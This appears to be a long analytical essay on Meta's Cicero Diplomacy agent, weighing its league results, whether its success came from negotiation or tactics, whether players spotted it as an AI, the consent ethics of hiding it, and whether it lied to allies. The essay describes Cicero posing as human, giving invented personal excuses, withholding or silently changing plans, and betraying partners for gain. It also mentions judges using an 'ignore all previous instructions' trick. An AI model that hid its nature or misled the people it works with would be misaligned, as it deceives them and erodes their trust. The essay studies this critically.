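Much of the press coverage went further than these figures allow. The Washington Post's *Meta's new AI is skilled at a ruthless, power-seeking game* (2022) reported that Cicero wins "more frequently than not". Cicero's mean score of 25.8% rules this out if winning means outright victory. If it means finishing with the highest score of the seven players, Cicero may have done so in more than half its games, but the mean score can't confirm it. An average player would finish first in about one game in seven.

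A smaller but more common error was to put Cicero in the top 10% of players without saying that this counted only those who had played more than one game. The Washington Post, Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) and a forum post titled *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* all did this. Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* merged two results into one, reporting that Cicero came second of 19 in a "five-game league tournament".

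Headlines often made stronger claims than their articles. Gizmodo's *Meta’s ‘Cicero’ AI Trounced Humans at Diplomacy Without Revealing Its True Identity* gives the league figures correctly, including the condition attached to them. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* says that Cicero was not superhuman and that around 10% of its human opponents beat it. That percentage is about right for average scores, since nine of the 82 opponents had a higher average than Cicero. It doesn't measure results in individual games, in which even a self-described poor player could finish ahead of Cicero twice in three attempts.

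The word "mastered" came from the editor's summary that accompanied the paper in *Science*, which Wongkamjan and colleagues quote. Meta's own announcement was more careful. Meta AI (2022) called Cicero a breakthrough "toward" an AI that has mastered negotiation and persuasion, and the first to reach "human-level performance" in Diplomacy. The league results support the second claim well. In *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a news story reprinted by USC ICT, Yoram Bachrach of DeepMind, who had worked on Diplomacy himself, called the results "spectacular", and Zhou Yu of Columbia University spoke of "human parity". The story's own summary was that Cicero "can beat many humans".

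Expert players mostly thought highly of Cicero's play, though some had worked on it. Goff said that many people soften their approach or start to seek revenge during a game, and that Cicero never does. He called it "ruthless in executing its strategy", but not in a way that annoys the other players. CaptainMeme, a professional player, recorded a commentary on a whole blitz game against Cicero. According to Marginal Revolution, CaptainMeme hardly mentioned the AI and discussed the game as one against six very good players.

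Mowshowitz disagreed. From a video of one game between a person and six bots, he judged Cicero's planning "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy". He also thought the trait Goff admired, never taking revenge, was a weakness because it makes a player safe to betray. Cicero therefore benefits from it only while opponents think they are facing a person who might retaliate. The human player, as Russia, got into serious trouble. By Mowshowitz's account, the player recovered after the spring of 1904, partly by asking himself what a bot would do and taking advantage of it.

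One game is weak evidence for such a harsh judgment of Cicero's strategy, and a later experiment counts against that judgment. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games with people and Cicero, totaling more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero won nearly every game, including some against top players, and the researchers attributed this more to its strategy than to its conversation.

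## Did Cicero win through conversation or through tactics?

A player could score 25.8% in a league like Cicero's by persuading other people to help, or by choosing better orders than everyone else and talking just well enough to avoid turning them against it. The score alone doesn't distinguish between the two. Winning through persuasion would be evidence that an AI can recruit human allies, whereas winning through tactics would show that an AI with strong tactics can do well among people who talk, which is a much weaker reason to expect it to gain power through human supporters.

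Cicero's conversational and tactical skills are hard to separate, because a persuasive message in Diplomacy often points out a good move. Brown and colleagues give an example from a test game in which Cicero played France and one of the researchers played Turkey. Both wanted Tunis. Cicero suggested that Turkey take Serbia and Rome instead, and Turkey objected that both were impossible. Cicero then changed the researcher's mind with tactical analysis, listing the two fleet moves that would bring Rome within reach, and Turkey answered, "hm, you're right".

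A more useful question is how far Cicero's score would have fallen with worse messages, and how far with worse moves.

### Support orders before and after talking

Brown and colleagues looked for the effect of conversation in the 40 league games themselves. They computed a second set of orders for Cicero, the ones it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written. They did the same for Diplodocus-High, one of the two versions of Diplodocus, which ignores messages altogether. They then counted the support orders that passed between countries. These are the averages per game:

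| Orders | Supports given to other countries | Supports that changed an outcome | Supported moves that the other country really made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, as played | 6.88 | 1.48 | 2.60 |
| Cicero, before talking | 5.78 | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.38 | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| Human players | 6.92 | 1.72 | 3.51 |

The last two columns include support a player received as well as support it gave. The last column counts what the researchers call coordinated supports, in which one country supports a move that the other country actually orders.

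Talking raised Cicero's coordinated supports by a quarter, from 2.08 to 2.60 a game. Supports that changed an outcome rose from 1.10 to 1.48 a game, or about three more every eight games. Conversation during a turn therefore helped Cicero coordinate its orders with other players', but the gain looks small for a player that scored twice as much as its opponents.

However, this comparison misses a good deal of persuasion. Suppose Cicero, playing France, plans from the start to move from Marseilles to Burgundy and talks England into supporting the move. The support counts as coordinated both in the orders as played and in the orders from before the talks, because Cicero's move is the same in both and the comparison keeps England's real order. A successful request like this adds nothing to the difference between the two rows. The difference comes from turns on which Cicero changed its own orders,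 perhaps because England offered help somewhere else. It is therefore better evidence of how well Cicero adapted to its conversations than of what it got other people to do.

The counts also leave out truces. A neighbor's agreement not to attack does not appear in the support orders, though it may free several units for use elsewhere. Cicero had also reached the positions themselves after conversations on earlier turns.

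The human players had 35% more coordinated supports than Cicero, although Cicero probably had more units on the board and so more chances to give and receive support. Yet the humans scored less than half as many points, so Cicero's advantage didn't come from coordinating its attacks with other players more often.

### Opponents that reward any friendly message

In simulated games, the researchers could stop Cicero from sending messages and observe the effect. Brown and colleagues seated one program among six copies of another and ran 280 games for each pairing, 40 as each country. The six opponents were copies of Cicero in some pairings and imitation agents in others. Imitation agents don't plan; they make the moves a good human player would probably make after the same conversation. With seven players, an equal share is again 14.3%.

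| Single player | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, with about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, silent | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, silent and ignoring all messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Imitation agent, silent | 1.1% | not tested |

Against imitation agents, conversation seems to be worth a great deal. Silence cut Cicero's score by more than half, and extra messages raised it to 50.4%. (The talkative version used the same message timing as Cicero in the league. The researchers switched this off for the other simulations to make the comparison with the imitation agent fairer.)

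The researchers distrusted this result because the content of the messages seemed to make no difference. When they removed the filters against nonsense, Cicero's score rose slightly, to 35.8%. When they removed all the filters and the intents, so that nothing tied the messages to Cicero's plans, it scored 35.5%. Both changes let more messages through, and the number of messages predicted the score almost perfectly. Even an imitation agent with no planning improved from 14.3% to 23.6% just by writing more.

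The same weakness made the false thank-you work. In the human games, players who exchange many friendly messages are usually allies, so an imitation agent cooperates with anyone who writes a lot. People may share this tendency to some degree, but most would surely notice if a chatty neighbor kept attacking them.

Copies of Cicero were much harder to win over this way. Against six of them, the talkative version scored 15.7%, plus or minus 1.2 points, which is not clearly better than an equal share. A version without intents or filters scored 14.5%. But a Cicero that sent no messages and ignored those it received scored only 10.5%, about a quarter less than an equal share. Among Ciceros, then, a player needed to take part in the conversation, but the amount and quality of its messages hardly mattered. Part of the silent version's loss may also come from ignoring messages, but the researchers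 did not test a Cicero that read messages without sending any against these opponents.

The same simulations roughly indicate how much planning contributed. The imitation agent, which talks but does not plan, fell almost 10 points short of an equal share when playing among six Ciceros. The Cicero that ignored conversation fell less than 4 points short. Against six imitation agents, removing either Cicero's ability to write messages or its planner lowered its share by about 18 points. If human opponents are somewhere between these two groups, more suspicious than imitation agents but more responsive to friendliness than Ciceros, planning mattered at least as much as conversation and possibly more than twice as much.

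### A silent program among silent people

Diplodocus's results against people show how well planning like Cicero's can work without conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues ran a 200-game tournament of Diplomacy without dialogue, in which four programs each played 50 games. Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points. They ranked first and third among participants with at least five games, in a rating that adjusts for opponents and countries. The person who ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games.

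These scores are very close to Cicero's 25.8%, under the same scoring rule and five-minute turns. The games differed in length, because each ended at random in 1909 or later, and they drew on a different group of players. Diplodocus also had a disadvantage that Cicero did not, because the players knew that each game included a program, though not which player it was. Brown and colleagues mention that a number of them had tried to identify it to attack it.

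A program can therefore reach Cicero's score against people by choosing good moves, without any skill at conversation. But nobody can talk in dialogue-free games, so a silent player is at no disadvantage. In Cicero's league, the six people could make private deals with one another, and a seventh player who never answered would have been an obvious target.

Experts disagreed about how much of Diplodocus's skill would carry over to press games, in which players exchange messages. Bakhtin and colleagues had three experts each review 28 games without knowing which program had played. One found that Diplodocus-High, like many great players of dialogue-free Diplomacy, made little effort to cooperate, and predicted that this "will not hold up in press games". Another praised the same program for matching its supports to human moves and signaling as people would. All three named one of the two versions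 of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to work with.

A co-author of the Cicero paper was more optimistic, writing in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog that strategy and tactics from dialogue-free games carry over to some extent. The co-author added that expert players generally considered Cicero's strategy and tactics extremely strong but saw room for improvement in its dialogue. This is a secondhand summary of the experts' views from someone with a stake in Cicero's reputation. Still, a member of the team had little reason to play down the dialogue, which was the new part of the system.

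BRBot, another program in the tournament, shows how well a poor partner can do by making good moves. It learned to play the best response to a model that imitates people. It averaged 23%, even though two of the three experts rated its ability to cooperate as poor and the third thought it signaled friendship to so many countries at once that the signals meant nothing.

Diplodocus could also win people over through its moves. As Germany, it built mainly fleets and sent them toward Scandinavia, which left its border with France weak. Markus Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that most of those playing France passed up the chance to attack because they saw no threat in a Germany made up of fleets. He called this a strong pitch for an alliance. Even if Cicero won mainly through tactics, some of those tactics may have worked by making people more willing to cooperate.

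### Three talkers at a table of seven

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the value of conversation in the 180 games in which versions of Cicero played one another. In each game, they chose three of the seven players at random to send messages, while the other four played silently. All three talkers in a game used the same kind of message, and the researchers ran 60 games with each kind:

- Cicero's ordinary messages
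- only those messages from which a language parser could extract a game action, such as a move
- random messages from earlier games, matched to the sender's country, the recipient's country and the game year

Each game lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes for messages in each. The researchers used a regression to estimate how each kind of message and each country affected the number of supply centers a player gained. Among the kinds of message, those about game actions added the most, at 0.2 centers, with a 95% range from −0.5 to 0.9. That is far below the 2.8 centers gained by playing France rather than Russia. The researchers took this as support for their hypothesis that tactics drive Cicero's performance.

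The 0.2 gain is over random messages, though, so it doesn't show what a Cicero loses by sending nothing. It does suggest that the meaning of the messages made little difference between Ciceros, which fits Meta's simulations. The range also leaves room for a moderate benefit, since seven players sharing 34 centers average 4.9 each, and 0.9 would be almost a fifth of that.

The design also limited what conversation could achieve. With three talkers, only three of the 21 pairs of countries could exchange messages, and some of those pairs would have been too far apart to help each other. In Meta's simulations, the silent Cicero instead faced six players who could all make deals with one another, which may be why it did noticeably worse without conversation there.

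The comparison with France does not measure tactics either. All seven players had the same planner and drew their countries by lot, so the 2.8 centers reflect which country a player happened to draw. The experiment shows that the content of messages between Ciceros matters less than the country a player gets. To find out how much tactics matter, the researchers would have had to vary them, as Meta did by putting an imitation agent in Cicero's seat.

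### Twenty-four games with people

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games with human players, two to four in each, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. In total, people held 69 seats and Cicero held 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each game had 14 movement turns, and each turn lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Cicero's league. The players knew from the start that they would face a program.

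Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but they also held 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had had the same chance of winning, Cicero would have won about 14 games. Luck alone would produce 20 or more wins only about 1% of the time, so Cicero was very probably the stronger player. But on average, a copy won only 20% of its games, compared with 6% for a person and 14% if every seat had had the same chance.

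Cicero also finished with more centers on average than people did for each of the seven countries. The gap was widest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centers and people 1.0, and for Turkey, with 6.9 and 1.1. The averages for Italy were nearly equal, at 4.1 and 3.9. Some of these averages come from very few games. For example, people played England only five times.

Cicero used both tactics and conversation, so its wins alone can't show how much each contributed. An average game also had four copies of Cicero and three people, so the copies may have benefited from shared habits, as copies of DORA did. The researchers' case for tactics therefore depends on a separate measurement of persuasion.

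Before each negotiation period, the human players entered the orders they were planning to give, and the researchers recorded Cicero's intents. They then used the parser to find messages in which one player suggested a move to another. They counted a suggestion as successful persuasion if the recipient made the move and had not already planned it.

| Who made the suggestion | To a person | To Cicero |
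|---|---|---|
| A person | 21.1% successful | 8.6% successful |
| Cicero | 10.9% successful | 7.0% successful |

When the target was a person, human players succeeded about twice as often as Cicero. The method makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain the gap. In a check of about 4,800 messages, 81% of the cases it flagged were real persuasion (precision), and it found 72% of the real cases (recall). However, it looks back only one message, so it misses persuasion that takes a longer exchange. If people persuade one another mostly in long conversations, the true gap is wider.

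Other features of these games may make Cicero look less persuasive than it was in the league. Cicero only proposes orders that it already predicts are reasonably likely, and a suggestion could not count as a success if the recipient was planning those orders anyway. The human players also knew they were dealing with a program and became fairly good at telling which players it controlled. Some may have ignored a suggestion for that reason, which players in the league did not have.

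Cicero partly made up for its lower success rate by writing more. It sent an average of 205 messages per seat and people sent 107, while attempts at persuasion made up about 8% of messages for both. At those rates, Cicero would have made nearly twice as many attempts per game. (A footnote in the paper has people making more attempts per game, but the message counts imply the opposite.)

Even so, successes were rare. Cicero sent 6,960 messages to people, so it made roughly 560 attempts and succeeded about 60 times. That is less than one changed human move per copy of Cicero per game, which seems too little to explain its lead on the board. But the method counts only specific moves, so it may miss cases where Cicero persuaded someone to become an ally or to leave a border alone for the rest of the game.

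The players' impressions are consistent with this. In 42 survey responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, while 31% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with other players.

Cicero was also hard to persuade. People's suggestions changed its moves 8.6% of the time, compared with 21.1% when they made suggestions to one another. Much of this resistance probably came from the planning that also protected it against the false thank-you. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses one part of that planning, Cicero's value model, to estimate how likely it is that a player who asks another for a specific order is being deceptive. The value model doesn't take messages as input, so tactical skill can help even with judging whether a request is deceptive.

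### Which messages go with success among people

If conversation decides games between people, players who gain centers should talk differently from those who lose them. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* looked for such differences in about 4,000 human games from webDiplomacy. A language model marked every message for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and passing on information about a third player. The researchers compared each player's use of these tactics with the number of centers they gained or lost over the game year.

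All eight tactics correlated positively with gains, though none strongly. Discussing moves had the highest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20. A correlation of 0.24 means the tactic accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Models trained on the tactics to predict whether a player would gain centers were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

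Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers who had the same number of centers at the time, so it is less likely that winners talked more only because they had more units to discuss. The talk may still not have caused the wins. Two players who have found a promising attack will naturally discuss its details, and the attack may succeed because it is a good one.

Cicero's intents consist entirely of moves, so it was built for the kind of message most closely associated with gains in the ranking. It had no plan for building rapport. This advantage came partly from its planner, because a program needs good moves in order to discuss moves well. The study did not include Cicero's own games or test whether a program that used more of these tactics would win more often.

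### The experiment that nobody ran

This evidence favors tactics as the main source of Cicero's lead, but it doesn't show that Cicero could have done as well without conversation. A player who is only average at negotiating but much better at choosing moves can finish well ahead, as long as the others are willing to deal with that player. The most plausible account of the league seems to be that Cicero's messages let it join the same bargaining as everyone else, and its planning got more out of the resulting deals. On this view, the league shows that people will accept an AI as an ally when they take it for a person, but not that the AI is unusually persuasive.

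The decisive test would be to enter a silent Cicero in a league of people who talk to one another and don't know it is there, then compare its score with the ordinary version's. No one has run this experiment. An average that was still about 25% would show that the messages contributed very little to Cicero's results, while a fall to 14% or lower would show that its success depended on them.

The silent version might score poorly even if Cicero's messages had persuaded nobody, since people may attack a neighbor who never answers because silence looks hostile. A third version that answered politely and chatted but never proposed a move could settle this. If it did as well as the ordinary Cicero, the benefit would come from being sociable rather than from winning particular favors.

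Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten more games between people and a Cicero restricted mostly to messages about moves. These games would test whether its other messages matter, but not what happens when it sends none.

Five to ten games would also be far too few. In the Diplodocus tournament, an average over 50 games had a standard error of about 4 points. If scores varied as much in the new experiment, only a difference of about 13 points or more would stand out from chance after 40 games with each version. That is larger than Cicero's lead over an equal share. With 200 games each, a difference of about 6 points would stand out.

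## Did players notice that they faced an AI?

During Cicero's league games, nobody sent a message suggesting they thought one of the players was an AI. Brown and colleagues report that one person said in the chat after a game that they suspected one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but this did not lead other players to identify it. The researchers conclude that Cicero passed as a human player in 40 games with 82 people.

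If Cicero's opponents took it for a person, the league shows how an AI fares among people who don't know that it is an AI. An AI that openly looked for human allies would be in a different position, because people could join forces against it or refuse to deal with it.

### How much does silence prove?

Meta's researchers based their conclusion on what players wrote, which is weaker evidence than a test in which people have to guess. Such a test makes people consider that they may be talking to a machine, and it produces right and wrong answers that researchers can count. In the league, a player who suspected Cicero and kept quiet left the same record as one who never thought about it. (Wongkamjan and colleagues write that Meta asked players afterwards whether any opponent had been a computer, but the 2022 paper reports no answers to such a question.)

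A player who recognized Cicero also had some reason to keep quiet. Telling Cicero would achieve nothing, and telling a rival would give away useful knowledge, although a player who wanted help against Cicero might do it anyway. If players had recognized Cicero 20 times across the league's 240 human seats, with a one in ten chance each time of saying so in a message, there would still have been a 12% chance that nobody sent such a message.

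The players' silence is some evidence that they did not notice the AI, because they saw a lot of Cicero. It exchanged about 49 messages with each opponent in an average game, and 45 of the 82 people played it more than once. But the site hid usernames during play, so a player who suspected an account in one game could not recognize it in the next.

Five-minute turns probably helped to hide the mistakes that got past Cicero's filters. Brown and colleagues suspect that these mistakes didn't give Cicero away because players were short of time and because people occasionally make similar ones. A player keeping up six conversations has 50 seconds for each, and must also write orders, so a message about a fleet that doesn't exist looks like a hasty mistake. Cicero could also produce very human excuses, such as claiming to be on a call with its girlfriend.

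Mike Lewis, a member of Cicero's team, said that spotting the AI in the team's internal games was sometimes surprisingly hard, even for someone who knew what clues to look for. cbrew (2022) relays his remark in *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed*.

### What did Meta tell the players?

webDiplomacy notified its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some kinds of game let people play against AI agents. Nobody told Cicero's opponents that there was an AI in their particular game. In the supplement, Brown and colleagues give two reasons for this. They wanted to see how well Cicero could pass as human when players had no warning, and they thought a warning would make it harder to evaluate Cicero fairly. They expected players to try to find the AI and then to be biased for or against working with it, especially in a study designed to compare AI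 with people.

After the experiments, the researchers told all participants that they had played with an AI. They also gave participants a way to contact the team and asked for consent to publish their exchanges with Cicero.

The ethical objection is that people should be able to decide whether to take part in an experiment before it begins. According to Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, the usual standard is that participants receive the relevant information, understand it and agree without undue pressure. Researchers can typically deceive them only if the study carries no physical or psychological risk, has high value and includes a clear procedure for telling them the truth immediately afterwards.

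Trott was writing about a different experiment, in which researchers had language models pose as users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView and try to change people's opinions. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning.

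Cicero's case is milder. The Reddit researchers broke the forum's rules, told its moderators only after the study, and let the models invent personal histories, including one as a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Meta had the cooperation of webDiplomacy, which carried a notice about AI research, and the deception took place in a board game. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Kestas, a co-owner of the site, said Meta had helped replace its dated interface. According to the article, this earned the company a good deal of goodwill. Andrew Goff said on Reddit that, judging by the feedback he had received, people had enjoyed the league.

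Trott's example of the Turing test partly supports Meta. In that test, people try to tell a machine from a human by talking to it, and the organizers don't have to reveal which is which until afterwards. But people in a Turing test know that they are in one. Cicero's opponents had only the site's general notice, and the site's owners could not consent for them. Someone who played in August had to wait until at least mid-October to learn that they had faced an AI. They could still refuse publication then, but it was too late to refuse to take part.

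Meta could have announced at the start that an AI might join some of the league's games, without saying which ones. That would have answered much of the objection, but it would also have changed the experiment, because some players would have tried to identify the AI.

The researchers discussed how others might misuse this kind of technology to manipulate people, and mentioned rules that require bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings as one possible safeguard. They did not argue that AI systems in general should hide what they are.

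### Players who hunt the machine

In earlier games of Diplomacy without dialogue, players had tried to identify Meta's program so they could attack it, but often they could not tell it apart from the other players. Anonymity may therefore have protected Cicero from a coalition. Players in the earlier games could not tell one another whom they suspected, but those in Cicero's league could have shared their suspicions in private and agreed on a joint attack. No player can hold off an attack by several neighbors for long, and one person who recognized Cicero might have been enough to start one.

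Telling players they faced an AI would have weakened Cicero's planning too. Cicero predicted their moves on the assumption that they took it for another person who played partly from habit, but it chose its own orders almost entirely by calculation. Opponents who knew it was an AI could have predicted its moves more accurately. Mowshowitz pointed out that they could also have betrayed it with less fear of revenge.

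cbrew thought that players who knew they faced an AI might ally against it because it seemed weak or dangerously strong, but might also seek it out as a partner if it noticed opportunities they had missed. cbrew suggested repeating the study but warning players about the AI, and perhaps rewarding them for spotting it.

Diplodocus did well against people who knew that every game included a program, so a general warning does not necessarily ruin a program's score. But those people played without messages, which gave them fewer clues about which player was the program and no way to organize against it.

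### Asking people to guess

Wongkamjan and colleagues warned the people in their 24 games that an AI might be playing, and asked them to guess whether each opponent was human. The average F-score of these guesses rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. People playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77. The researchers conclude that Cicero can no longer pass as human once people know that an AI may be playing.

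An F-score combines precision (here, the share of "bot" guesses that are right) with recall (the share of bots that the player finds).

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect player scores 1, but the score a player can get without any skill depends on how many bots there are. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats, so in an average game 69% of a human player's six opponents were bots. With that share, three ways of guessing give these results:

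| Way of guessing | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for each opponent | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Call every opponent a bot | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Find 81% of the bots, with 81% of "bot" guesses right | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

On this reading, players did no better after the first turn than if they had tossed coins, and no better at the end than if they had called everyone a bot. The rise from 0.58 to 0.81 could mean that they learned to recognize Cicero, or only that they became readier to suspect anybody. (Games with more people in them had fewer bots to find. If each player counts equally, calling everyone a bot scores between 0.76 and 0.81, depending on how many people sat in each game.)

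Even the player in the last row, who has some skill, correctly identifies only 74% of opponents, compared with 69% for someone who calls them all bots. That player also mistakes about four in ten human opponents for bots.

However, the paper doesn't define its F-score precisely enough to settle the matter. It describes the task as identifying other players as Cicero, which suggests the calculation above, but it doesn't state which answer counts as a positive or how the scores were averaged. If the researchers took the mean of one F-score for finding bots and another for finding humans, calling everyone a bot would score only 0.41, and 0.81 would show considerable skill. Separate counts of right and wrong guesses for bots and for people would resolve this. Until someone publishes them, the claim that people can reliably identify Cicero is plausible but unproven.

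The players were divided. In 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed, though a player who identified most of them could still have disagreed. People who had played Cicero before scored higher than first-timers. They may have learned its habits, or that most of their opponents were usually bots.

### Lying to a suspected machine

The players also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral. They marked 273 messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues give these as 3.7% and 0.6%, which looks like a sixfold difference, but both percentages are shares of all 7,395 messages that people sent. People wrote more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to one another, so the fairer comparison divides each number of lies by the messages sent to that kind of player:

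| Recipient | Lies | Messages received from people | Share that were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 273 | 5,151 | 5.3% |
| Other people | 45 | 2,276 | 2.0% |

People therefore lied to Cicero about 2.7 times as often as to one another. The researchers explain this by saying that people believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. That would fit Mowshowitz's argument about revenge, but the figures don't test the explanation. Cicero was usually the stronger player, and people may have more reason to mislead a strong neighbor, whether they think it is an AI or a human. The figures also cover all messages to Cicero, including those from players who thought it was human.

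An automatic check flagged broken commitments about specific moves in 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of their messages to other people. Only about half the flagged cases are genuine, and the check cannot detect a false offer of friendship. In one of the researchers' examples, Cicero, as Turkey, proposed an alliance to a person playing Italy, who only pretended to accept. Lies of this kind could explain why players reported telling Cicero more lies without breaking more commitments about moves.

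These games cannot show what six people would do to a single AI they had identified, because machines outnumbered humans in an average game.

### Can people recognize newer models?

Recent language models can pass as human even when people are trying to catch them. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then choose which was the person. Because one of the two was always a machine, guessing would be right 50% of the time, which avoids the difficulty with Cicero's F-score.

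Across 1,023 games with students and paid online participants, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without those instructions. The judges were not merely guessing, since they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as the human only 23% of the time.

In a second experiment, judges had a full 15 minutes and a typical conversation ran to 22 messages, but they still chose GPT-5, acting the same part, as the human in 59% of games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently affected accuracy. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried a trick, such as telling the other party to ignore all previous instructions, but few did this and most relied on small talk.

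Cicero's opponents had no reason to try such tricks, and five minutes of Diplomacy leaves little time for them. The Turing tests therefore make it more believable that a modern system could go undetected in a league like Cicero's, even if players had a general warning. They don't prove it, because a Diplomacy player also sees an opponent's moves over several game years and can benefit from correctly identifying an AI.

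### Do people cooperate less with a known AI?

Several experiments have found that people act differently when they know their partner is an AI, though not everywhere or with every kind of AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025), people who knew their partner was an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games tested, which involved trust, cooperation, coordination and bargaining.

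*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) compared about 200 people in Japan with a similar number in the United States. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate, but each can do better by exploiting the other. American participants cooperated with humans 49% of the time and with AI agents 36% of the time. In Japan the two figures were 41% and 42%. The American gap was barely statistically significant, and only in a test for a difference in the expected direction.

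Of these experiments, the closest to Diplomacy is in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its 1,152 participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round. As in Diplomacy, partners exchanged messages before each choice and did not have to keep their promises. Some participants played with people and others with language models instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair models considered the common good but gave slightly more weight to their own interest.

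People who knew they were playing with an AI cooperated less with the selfish agents than people did with other humans. They also cooperated less with the cooperative agents, which always kept their promises. With the fair agents, which occasionally broke theirs, people cooperated about as much as with humans, but they broke their own promises to these agents more often than people did to one another.

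The main results were the same when Wang and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partners were human. An AI's behavior may therefore affect cooperation more than its label does, and an AI may not need to hide what it is to win a partner. But each participant dealt with one partner at a time and, unlike a Diplomacy player, could not warn others or organize an attack on the AI.

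## Was Cicero honest with its allies?

An AI that relies on the same person more than once has to keep its promises, or at least appear to. Brown and colleagues concluded that their method of controlling Cicero's messages had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined records of the same league games in *AI Deception* and called Cicero "an expert liar". The two teams disagree about both what Cicero did and what counts as lying.

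### Four ways to mislead an ally

Suppose that Cicero is playing France and that England trusts it. Cicero could mislead England in several ways, and its design treated them very differently:

| Way of misleading | Example | Effect of Cicero's design |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Cicero promises support while it plans to attack | Discouraged for the current turn's moves, barely controlled for anything else |
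| Withholding a plan | Cicero plans to attack and doesn't mention it | Encouraged |
| Changing a plan silently | Cicero plans to give the support it promises, then switches to an attack without telling England | Allowed, with a very small penalty |
| Causing a false belief by any route | Cicero says only true things, but they lead England to leave its coast open | Allowed, and slightly favored |

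Causing a false belief is the broadest category, since it includes every successful lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that some top Diplomacy players deceive on purpose without ever saying anything untrue, which is why this category matters in the game.

Cicero's language model learned to write from people who sometimes lied, so the researchers had to keep it from learning to lie. If a player wrote "I won't attack Belgium" and then attacked Belgium, pairing that message with the player's real orders in the training data could have taught the model to deny an attack whenever the plan was to attack. The researchers therefore labeled messages with the intent their words expressed, and left out the turns that most suggested lying. During play, Cicero's intents contained its real plan at that moment.

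This worked less well when Cicero's plans were hostile. People rarely warn the player they are about to attack, so the language model had few honest examples to learn from. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes took the model outside the range of its training. An intent also covered only the moves of Cicero and the person it was writing to. The moves it listed for later turns were predictions of what people would do, so a promise about next year did not come from Cicero's planner. The intent included nothing that corresponded to claims about a third player or about Cicero's own life.

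Cicero was designed to withhold some information. In the supplement, Brown and colleagues compare Diplomacy to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce that they are about to play rock, and one of Cicero's filters removed messages that would give away too much. Andrew Goff, the champion on the team, told Vice that Cicero did not volunteer information without a purpose but usually answered specific questions honestly. He also said that it performed better when it didn't lie, even if that meant telling people it was attacking them. He reasoned that a player who is honest about an attack will also be believed when promising not to attack.

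Goff gave no figures for this, and Meta's simulations don't support it. A version of Cicero whose messages had no link to its plans scored about as well as the ordinary one. But the simulated opponents may have been worse than people at remembering who had misled them.

Nothing in the design required Cicero to keep to a plan it had announced. It recalculated its plan after every message and submitted the latest version. Only the small bonus for human-like moves in its final choice of orders favored keeping its word. If people in Cicero's position would keep a certain promise 99 times for every time they broke it, keeping it earned Cicero

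0.003 × ln(99) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 percentage points of expected score. In the sample game used earlier to explain the scoring, the player with five centers would gain at least four points by capturing a sixth and holding it to the end. So if Cicero expected a betrayal to win it a center for good, the gain would outweigh the bonus even for a promise that almost everyone would keep.

Cicero also had no component for telling a partner that the plan had changed. The filter for damaging messages worked against such warnings, because a warning would help the partner defend and so lower Cicero's expected score from the attack.

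The same filter matters for false beliefs in general, because it favored messages whose effects on the recipient's moves suited Cicero, regardless of whether they left the recipient with an accurate picture. All the candidate messages started from Cicero's real plan, which limited how false they could be. But if one true message would put England on its guard and another would not, Cicero was more likely to send the second.

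### How honest is "largely honest"?

Members of Cicero's team defended its honesty by pointing to what it planned when it wrote each message. Mike Lewis wrote on Twitter in 2022 that it would "never intentionally backstab", a phrase Park and colleagues quote. He added that its messages matched its current plans, but that it sometimes changed its mind. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official likewise said that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed, but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Goff wrote in the same thread that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, and that one could see it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

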